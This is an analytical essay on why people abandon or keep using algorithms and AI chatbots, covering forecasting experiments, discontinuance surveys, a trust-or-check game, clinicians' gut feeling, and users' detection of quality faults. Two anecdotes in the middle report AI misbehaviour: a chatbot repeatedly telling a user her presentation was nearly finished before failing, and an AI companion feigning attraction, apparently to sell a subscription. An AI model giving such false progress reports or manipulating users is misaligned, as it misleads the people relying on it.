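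None of these techniques depends on whether the algorithm is good. An organisation that lets staff slightly adjust a tool's output, or tells them that their colleagues like it, could reduce disuse of a sound tool but also increase misuse of a defective one. Showing staff a tool's past accuracy is safer, because a defective tool would have a poor record.

### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not always resist algorithms. In six experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This effect, which the team called algorithm appreciation, held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of which songs would be popular and which people would be attracted to each other. Other researchers who were asked to predict the results expected the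 opposite.

The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between it and their own estimate. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly. They took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Expert resistance is therefore weak evidence that a tool is bad, at least when the experts can't point to something the tool has missed.

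Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, suggests that the two sets of findings are compatible if algorithm aversion is partly a dislike of outside advice. That explains why people prefer their own forecasts, but not why Dietvorst's participants also chose another person's forecasts over the model's after seeing it perform. Whether people have seen the model make mistakes explains more of the difference, since Dietvorst's participants, too, favoured the model when they had not seen its mistakes.

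*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to be personalised. Predicting sales is one task that meets both conditions. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions were met, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. If ratings follow a bell curve, the second figure means that about 69% of people rated the AI below the average rating for a human.

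When a task called for personalisation, people still preferred humans to a more capable AI, by 0.43 after eight outliers were removed. A hospital that responds to patients' reluctance by making a diagnostic tool more accurate may therefore not be addressing the cause of that reluctance.

These averages have two limitations. MIT Sloan explains that coders, not participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the ratings may not match what participants thought. The results also varied widely. According to the study's supplement, again without the outliers, 80% of new studies that met both conditions should find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion.

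Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) conducted a separate meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21. They argue that consumers' resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

Part of that problem is how algorithm aversion is defined. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public rejected correct advice from an AI 45.1% of the time, and participants at the US Military Academy 44.4%. Both groups did this more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The researchers coded every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but a person who would have rejected the same advice from a colleague is not averse to algorithms, so the figures are better evidence of disuse than of aversion.

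### Mistakes anyone can see

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In four experiments reported in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise as mistakes. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, both for a statistical model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task.

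In those two experiments, people avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) summarises the usual account, which is that people lose more trust in an algorithm than in a human after an error. The two experiments conflict with that account. One possible explanation is that algorithms and people tend to make different mistakes. If algorithms' errors look absurd more often, people will abandon algorithms more often even though they apply the same standard to both. Müller-Trede and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated an influential earlier experiment and concluded that blatant mistakes contributed to participants' aversion to the algorithm.

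### Is it an error to quit?

The full title of the 2015 paper says that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them err. The bonuses show that the bets were bad, but a reasonable inference can lead to a bad bet. Participants' beliefs in the first experiment help show whether their inferences were reasonable. After the participants had placed their bets and made their official forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues asked them how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row of the table gives the real rates, calculated from the average bonuses.

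| What people had seen | Expected success, model | Expected success, self |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual success** | **18%** | **14%** |

People were right to think less of the model after watching it. Its forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles, only slightly better than the 25 or so it would have been off by if it had answered "50" for every student, assuming the students were evenly spread. The participants' own forecasts were less accurate, off by about 27.

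Participants who had seen only the model perform thought they could do better, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves. Their mistake was to cut their estimate of the model sharply while barely changing their estimate of themselves. If a model built on hundreds of past students misses by that much, the students are probably hard to predict, and a newcomer should expect to miss by at least as much.

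"Erroneously" is a much better description of people who had seen both forecasters. On average they thought the model was more accurate, yet most of them bet on themselves. Group averages can hide differences between individuals, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

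Outside the laboratory, users rarely see 15 scored forecasts, and may see only a single error from a system they cannot inspect. How much that error should count depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a defective tool is to make it than a sound one. Suppose 1% of tools have a serious defect, and that a defective tool makes an absurd mistake in one case in 20, while a sound tool does so in one in 1,000. The ratio is 50, and one absurd mistake raises the probability of a defect from 1% to about 34%. If defective tools make a moderate mistake in 30% of cases and sound ones in 20%, the ratio is 1.5, and one such mistake raises the probability only to about 1.5%. It can therefore be sensible to react more strongly to blatant mistakes. The inference is weaker when what is easy for people differs from what is easy for the software, because a tool may then fail at something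 trivial and still be excellent at its job.

An error also lowers a tool's success rate more when the tool has a short record. If it has been right in 9 of 10 cases, one more error lowers the rate from 90% to 82%, but if it has been right in 900 of 1,000, the rate falls only to 89.9%.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that people who assume algorithms follow simple, fixed rules may take an error as evidence that the rule is bad, while a human's error has more possible explanations and leaves room for improvement. A fixed rule does repeat its mistake whenever the same case comes up, whereas a tired admissions officer may get it right the next day. This gives users a reason to stop using the algorithm, and the reason is stronger if they cannot tell which cases cause the mistake.

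An employee may also drop an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model of a worker who sees an algorithm's forecast and whose reputation depends on seeming skilled. Because highly skilled workers follow their own judgement, less skilled workers sometimes override the algorithm to look skilled, even when it is more accurate than they are. This is rational for the worker but harms the employer. An employer therefore needs to know whether overrides improve results before treating them as evidence against a tool.

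Dropping an algorithm improves results only if the alternative is better, and a short comparison may not show which is better. In the first experiment, 90 people compared themselves with the model on 15 students, and 29 did at least as well as the model, although it was better on average. If the variation in these results was mostly luck, a comparison would need about 120 students for the model to come out ahead 95% of the time.

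## Why individual users leave AI products

In the forecasting experiments, people had to choose between two forecasters, and many had seen how each performed. People who pay for a chatbot rarely get such a comparison, and nobody asks them to choose. They may gradually stop using it because it disappoints them or makes them uneasy, or because they object to the company behind it.

### Expectations, feelings and the intention to stop

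Researchers use the word *discontinuance* for when someone adopts a technology and later stops using it. In their standard explanation, users compare the product with what they expected. They are satisfied and keep using it if it measures up, but form an intention to stop if they are dissatisfied.

On this account, two people can reach opposite decisions about the same product. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of teachers' questions correctly. A teacher who expected 95% is disappointed, while a colleague who expected 60% is pleased. The disappointed teacher is more likely to leave, even if every alternative she has is less accurate.

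Newer versions of the model add feelings such as anxiety and frustration, which are shaped by beliefs about the product and influence the intention to stop using it. The model can therefore also account for people who leave a product that performed as they expected.

*Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (Du, Chen and He, 2026) surveyed 256 schoolteachers who had used generative AI in their teaching. The teachers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers estimated path coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one rating changes, on average, with a one-standard-deviation rise in another, holding the model's other predictors constant.

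| Belief about the AI | Feeling | Belief to feeling | Belief to intention to stop, through the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It produces false information | Anxiety | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Its workings are opaque | Anxiety | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| It threatens privacy | Anxiety | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| It is competent | Satisfaction | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| It adapts to my needs | Satisfaction | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| It is responsive | Satisfaction | 0.18 | −0.06 |

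The coefficient for the intention to stop was 0.46 from anxiety and −0.32 from satisfaction. The last column is the product of the coefficients along each path. For false information, this is 0.34 × 0.46, or about 0.16, a modest link equal to about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

False information was the strongest single source of anxiety, but it was the only one of the three worries that concerned bad output. A teacher can worry about privacy or opacity without having seen the tool make a mistake. Together, privacy and opacity were more strongly linked to the intention to stop using the tool (0.22) than false information was.

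Du and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that went with a strong intention to stop. They found three, all of which included anxiety and low satisfaction:

- privacy concerns and false information
- opacity and false information
- opacity and a low opinion of the AI's competence

These combinations accounted for about 71% of the strong intention in the sample. "Strong" here means only that a teacher's intention was above the median, and the average rating was 3.08, close to neutral.

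Du and He (2026), in *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English*, surveyed 746 Chinese university students who had used AI to learn English outside class, where no teacher makes them continue. Frustration was linked slightly more strongly to the intention to stop (0.36) than dissatisfaction was (0.31). Students' views of the tools were linked to that intention through both feelings, with combined strengths of 0.21 for finding the tools complicated, 0.19 for finding them worse than expected and 0.12 for seeing them as risky.

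Complexity put students off about as much as disappointment did. Four combinations went with a strong intention to stop using the tools: disappointment with dissatisfaction, perceived risk with dissatisfaction, complexity with frustration, and complexity with frustration among students who had not found the tools worse than expected. The comparison between dissatisfaction and frustration is shaky, though, because the published questionnaire lists the same statement ("I feel frustrated when AI tools fail...") under both.

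### Intending to leave and leaving

Both surveys measured people's beliefs, feelings and intentions at a single moment, so they cannot show which came first or whether anyone stopped using AI. For example, a teacher might first decide to give up a chatbot and then report more anxiety about it. The questions also combined stopping with cutting back, so they would count someone who only stops using AI for lesson plans.

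App data show what people do, but not why. *Gen AI Chatbots*, a May 2026 brief from the app-tracking company Apptopia, reports that half of occasional US users of AI apps dropped off in a given month, compared with almost none of the heaviest users. Heavy users who cut back became moderate users first.

About a quarter of the people who had left returned each month. If that rate applied equally to everyone who left, 58% would be back within three months. Many departures are therefore closer to unplanned pauses than to lasting exits. Surveys of whether people intend to stop cannot distinguish between the two.

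### A game of trusting and checking

A user can also respond to doubt by checking the product more often. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when this works. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, which resembles Nguyen's idea of relying on something without questioning it. In the game, a user deals with the same developer over several rounds, and the developer makes either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty.

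The table shows the user's average payoff per round in a ten-round game. It uses the researchers' main settings, in which a safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8, and assumes that each check subtracts 0.5 from the payoff.

| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round, and use the product only if it was safe last time | 3.50 | −0.58 |
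| Do the same, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Do the same, but stop using it and check only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 |

Users who check whether a product is safe protect other users by making unsafe products less profitable than safe ones. If a developer earns 4 per round from each user and pays 0.5 to make the product safe, or a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe, a safe product earns 3.5 per user. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks but averages 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If everyone starts out using the product, an unsafe version earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users never check, so a minority of about 11% who check can protect everyone else.

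When checking keeps developers safe, users who skip it do better. In the model, users with a safe developer get a payoff of 4 if they never check and 3.5 if they always check. Users copy whoever is doing better, so checking declines until unsafe products become profitable. In the simulations, developers stayed safe when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When a check reduced the payoff by 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. When it reduced the payoff by 1, a quarter of what a safe product is worth, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and use collapsed.

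Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can last:

- **Safe products that everyone uses.** This is stable if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of making it safe.
- **Unsafe products that nobody uses.** This is stable whenever unsafe products do users net harm.
- **Unsafe products that everyone uses.** This is stable if unsafe products still do users some net good and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

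The first two outcomes can both be stable under the same rules, so a tougher penalty may keep a market safe but fail to revive one that users have already abandoned.

In another set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error and occasionally tried strategies at random. When the cost of checking was 1, some users kept checking, which helped safe development survive. When the cost was 2, checking died out and use collapsed, although 56% of developers still developed safely when users and developers experimented at random more often.

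In the game, checking a product always reveals whether it is safe, which leaves out the hardest part of the real decision. Users in the game never leave a safe developer over a false suspicion, or check an unsafe product and find nothing wrong. In practice, a teacher who verifies a chatbot's dates learns little about what its maker does with pupils' data. Real users also leave because a product is complicated or frustrating, and those departures give a developer no reason to make it safer.

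### Using a chatbot without trusting it

Some people keep using chatbots even after catching them in serious mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and interviews in their homes and offices. Many felt that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to act on the world around them, and this feeling often mattered more to their continued use than accuracy or reliability.

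A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

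Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional accounts of trust may no longer explain how people use conversational AI, but the student's reaction fits the discontinuance model quite well. He expected unreliable answers, so a false one did not disappoint him. His reaction also fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since he relied on the chatbot without trusting it.

The study recruited people who used chatbots every day, so anyone who had quit after a bad mistake was unlikely to be in it. The finding is therefore better evidence about why people stay than about why others leave, and it cannot show that errors seldom drive people away. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the research and employed some of the researchers.

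Participants who trusted their own judgement were more likely to disengage when a chatbot got stuck, and one salesman switched to a competitor. Less confident participants sometimes blamed themselves, including one woman who kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and then berated herself for the wasted time. Continued use after an error may therefore reflect a user's self-doubt as much as the product's value.

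The schoolteachers' ratings show a similar gap between doubt and use. On average, they agreed that AI sometimes gives false information (3.71 out of 5), but their satisfaction with it was just as high (3.76). People who oppose AI may also keep using it. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes Cyrus Beschloss, head of the company Verb, as saying that everyone who calls themselves anti-AI uses it, though this is a generalisation and surely isn't true of everyone.

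People can also withdraw from a chatbot gradually. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had close relationships with chatbots. Updates sometimes erased a companion's personality, and moderation rules cut off conversations without warning. Some users avoided the topics that caused trouble, and one woman "downgraded" ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after a technical failure. Others doubted the companies' motives. An AI "girlfriend" told one man it was attracted to him after they had exchanged only a few sentences, which he took as a ploy to sell him a subscription.

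### Leaving because of the company

Users sometimes leave because of the maker's conduct, even when the product has not changed. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War, after its competitor Anthropic declined a deal. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The allied campaign Resist and Unsubscribe cited political donations and links to immigration enforcement, which were also unrelated to the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

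QuitGPT's own count of supporters reached 2.5 million, according to Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The count combines people who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the campaign on social media. Even if all of them had quit, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. ChatGPT has roughly 50 million paying subscribers, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, so OpenAI could have lost at most about 5% of them to the campaign.

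App data show that users reacted. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Kara Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the market-data company Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Daily US users fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

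Sensor Tower published percentages without the number of uninstalls, so it is hard to tell how large the surge was. Later figures are also hard to interpret because ChatGPT had many more users than a year earlier. Futurism reports that uninstalls were up 413% year on year in March and 132% in April. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* gives Sensor Tower's estimate that monthly users had grown by 78% in April. If that figure is also year on year, uninstalls per user rose by only about 30% in April.

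ChatGPT was already losing market share before the deal. Its share of daily US users among leading chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia's March brief. That is an average of 2.5 percentage points a month. Apptopia estimates that it fell another 3.3 points in March, to 38.7%. The boycott can therefore explain only a small part of the long decline.

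Apptopia estimates that Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. According to data from the web-analytics company Statcounter, Claude's share of visits from chatbots to websites more than doubled in March, then fell from 2.91% to 2.66% in April (TechRadar, 2026). People can use several chatbots, so neither measure shows how many had left ChatGPT.

OpenAI's own figures, in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), show that consumers of all ages sent more messages in the first quarter. But two of those three months came before the boycott, which the company does not mention. ChatGPT use could also have grown worldwide while falling in the United States.

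The boycott had some effect on OpenAI's public position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The amendment might satisfy users who left over surveillance, but not those who object to any military work. QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described concerns about OpenAI's power and influence.

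Other calls to quit have targeted the whole industry. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he cites an Anthropic employee's statement that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He relies on developers' own warnings about future systems, so a chatbot's good record today does not rebut his argument.

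People who leave over a company's conduct may still trust its product. Someone who refuses to fund military work can still expect ChatGPT to give excellent answers, while someone who fears that OpenAI will misuse their conversations no longer expects the company to serve their interests, and an uninstall doesn't show which of these reasons was behind it. A surge of uninstalls after a political controversy would probably occur whether or not the model was defective, so a hospital or business can learn very little from it about defects in the model.

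## When a sense that something is wrong is evidence

A user's feeling that something is wrong with a model can be useful evidence, but only if the user has that feeling more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. The hit rate is how often the feeling occurs when there is a fault, and the false-alarm rate is how often it occurs when there isn't. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio. These rates are largely unknown for people who use AI, but researchers have measured them for doctors.

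### Sick children who looked well

In 2004, researchers in Flanders, Belgium, recruited children who had been ill for no more than five days when they saw a family doctor or community paediatrician. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without a clear reason. The doctors recorded both before seeing any further test results, so knowing the outcome could not affect what they remembered.

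*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed the records of 3,890 children. Doctors judged 3,369 of them not to be seriously ill, but six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| Doctor's gut feeling | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Present or unsure | 2 | 44 |
| Absent | 4 | 3,319 |

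The gut feeling had a hit rate of 2 in 6 (33%) and a false-alarm rate of 44 in 3,363 (1.3%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363 before considering the gut feeling. Multiplying them by 25.5 gives about 1 to 22, so the gut feeling raises the risk from 0.2% to about 4%.

The feeling was therefore wrong 22 times out of 23, but it was still worth acting on because doing so could take little effort. A second look at 46 children, 1.4% of the group, might have caught a third of the missed infections. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced doctor and clear instructions to the parents. They warn that if inexperienced doctors referred every such child, emergency departments could face many unnecessary visits. A similarly reliable hunch about a piece of software would also justify checking it, but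 would rarely justify retiring it.

A lack of unease was much less informative. It lowered the estimated risk only from 0.18% to 0.12%, because doctors had felt no unease about four of the six infected children.

The ratio is imprecise because it is based on only two hits. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, which puts the risk after a gut feeling between 1.4% and 13%. A later paper, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, reports that gut feeling had limited value for children with fever in an emergency department, especially when it came from junior doctors. The likelihood ratio was only about 3. But 46 of the 162 children had a serious bacterial infection, so even this weaker gut feeling would raise the risk from 28% to about 55%.

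*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a study of children with respiratory infections, reports that doctors' gut feeling was associated with hospital admission, but that the association disappeared after the researchers took into account wheezing and visible effort in breathing. The doctors' unease seems to have been a response to signs that anyone could record. Similarly, if a strange reading on a monitor makes a nurse uneasy, the reading and the unease count as a single piece of evidence.

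In the Belgian study, a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was one of the strongest triggers of a doctor's gut feeling. Parents know what is normal for their child, much as daily users know what is normal for a tool. More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings separate from their clinical judgement, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the signs consciously. Their gut feelings were no more accurate than those of junior colleagues.

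### Two conditions for good intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions worked. Although they expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, they agreed on two conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The environment must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

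Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

People who use AI meet the conditions for reliable intuition on some tasks. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code sees within seconds whether it crashes, and can learn what bad code looks like. The same programmer gets no such feedback about a security hole that an attacker finds a year later. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for cases where a professional has real skill in one part of a job and little in another, and may not notice where the skill ends. Confidence doesn't help them find that limit, because people can feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions.

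Judging whether a model has got worse since last month is harder than judging whether one answer is wrong. The user has to compare today's answers with remembered answers to different tasks, and the system may answer the same question differently each time. The user normally doesn't find out whether the judgement was right. Cues the user learned on the old version can also stop working after an update.

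In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and tested them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. A suspicious chatbot user can make a milder version of this error by checking answers more closely, finding the kinds of mistakes the model always made, and concluding that it has gotten worse.

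### Call screeners with the wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better placed to spot a faulty tool. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used government records to rate each case from 1 to 20. (Oregon later dropped a similar tool.) If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

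A technical fault then caused some inputs to the calculation to be wrong, often with zeros in place of real values. Most scores stayed at or near the correct value, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

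Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory only because the score was wrong. The difference was larger when the software underestimated the risk. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Follow-up visits supported their choices, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

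Workers were therefore about twice as likely to decide to investigate when a score was too low as when it wasn't. If one score in ten was too low, a decision to investigate would raise the probability of that error only from 10% to 18%. A single disagreement is thus poor grounds for doubting a tool, but hundreds can form a pattern. The county might have found the zeros sooner if it had looked for what the cases of disagreement had in common.

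The workers did not need to suspect the software to succeed. They could hear the caller and look up the original records, so their own view of a case would often have been right whatever the score. They also took the tool into account, as the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience of screening calls without a score also helped. Newer staff without that experience might not do as well.

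The workers corrected many individual cases but apparently didn't discover the fault. The software showed them only a score, not the inputs behind it, so they couldn't see the zeros directly.

### Claude's hidden faults in 2025

In early August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent. It found three faults in the systems that run its models, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

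- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, a software change exposed a bug that sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration.

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. A hypothetical example shows why the early complaints were so hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of normal answers disappoint users, compared with 50% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of disappointing answers rises from 2% to 2.4%, which a user who sends 50 messages a day is very unlikely to notice. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 9.7%, and the same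 user gets about five disappointing answers a day instead of one.

The faults affected users unevenly. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message, while others saw nothing unusual. Such a fault should produce contradictory reports, even though the contradictions might suggest that users were imagining things.

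Anthropic's own tests missed the decline. The company says the tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the problem. It also denied ever reducing quality to cope with demand. Outsiders cannot check that denial, and a company would probably make it whether or not it was true, so it is very weak evidence. The detailed account of the bugs is more persuasive, particularly because it includes the embarrassing admission that the tests missed the problem.

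### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Two years earlier, many ChatGPT users had become convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was declining. Some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to prove the users right. They gave the same tasks to the versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. These are some of the results in the paper's revised version:

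| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering multi-step questions with a Wikipedia search tool | 1% | 38% |
| Answering US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |
| Giving an opinion when a survey asked for one | 98% | 22% |

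The results in the two code rows depend heavily on what the test counts. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code despite instructions to give only the code. A program that ran the answer unedited would have failed far more often, while a person who copied out the code would have been better off.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the paper's first version in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguished a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They also found that the mathematics test had used only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have got full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could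 do the task, and only the guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test and still found that accuracy dropped from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they left out composites with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test without checking anything else. The March version may not have worked this way, but its score is no evidence that it could test for primes. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it did hardly better than guessing.

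GPT-4's behaviour had therefore changed a great deal, and users whose prompts stopped working had reason to complain. The tests don't show that it had become less capable overall, or that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Another common explanation for the complaints, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it.

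In both 2023 and 2025, the users were better at sensing that something had changed than at explaining why. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, since users see many answers but get no feedback about a company's motives or servers.

### Complaints since then

In the autumn of 2025, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex also reported a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with the Codex team, 2025) reported that a week's investigation had found no single large cause but several smaller ones, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Long conversations, which Codex repeatedly summarised to save space, also made it less accurate.

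The investigation may have missed something. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch says they reported another fault in January 2026, with its cause and a way to reproduce it. The fault had first shipped on 1 October, so it was present throughout the investigation. This doesn't establish that the fault caused the complaints, but it shows why "we looked and found nothing large" should only partly reassure users.

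Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes to the product. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. A later bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and in April an instruction to write shorter answers reduced the quality of its code. Once again, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first, and the company says users' specific examples led it to the causes.

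Anthropic lowered the default deliberately. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the models themselves had not changed, but users who suspected it of trading some quality for speed were right about this change. Some had already cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes complaints that the company had "gaslit" its customers. After the explanation, one user still doubted that Anthropic had fixed everything.

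The latest complaints concern Google's Gemini. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll of Android Authority readers, with more than 1,200 votes, in which just under 65% of those who used Gemini said it had got worse. The invitation to vote was hardly neutral, because it appeared in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), where the writer called his own experience of the assistant "horrendous". Google had also just announced new limits for people on its free and cheapest plans, which could have annoyed them without affecting the quality of any answer. Interpreting the 65% requires knowing how many readers would say the same about a chatbot that hadn't changed, because if 60% would, the poll is almost worthless as evidence.

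The Claude and Codex investigations show that users can detect faults that a company's tests miss. We can't tell from them how often waves of complaints are false alarms, because companies have more reason to publish a report when they find a fault, and complaints that come to nothing may leave no public record.

### Turning unease into a test

An organisation can measure how accurate its staff's hunches are. First, anyone who feels uneasy about an output records the date, the prompt, the output and what seems wrong with it, preferably before reading other people's complaints. Klein's premortem technique may help if staff are reluctant to criticise a tool their managers have chosen. The team imagines that the project has already failed, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why.

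The next step is to replace a vague complaint, such as "it feels lazier," with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as "it leaves out more drug allergies from patient summaries than it did in June." A hospital can check this prediction and say in advance what result would end the worry. The Codex team worked this way, listing possible causes and investigating them one at a time. For instance, it found two stray line breaks in the model's instructions, then established that they made no difference.

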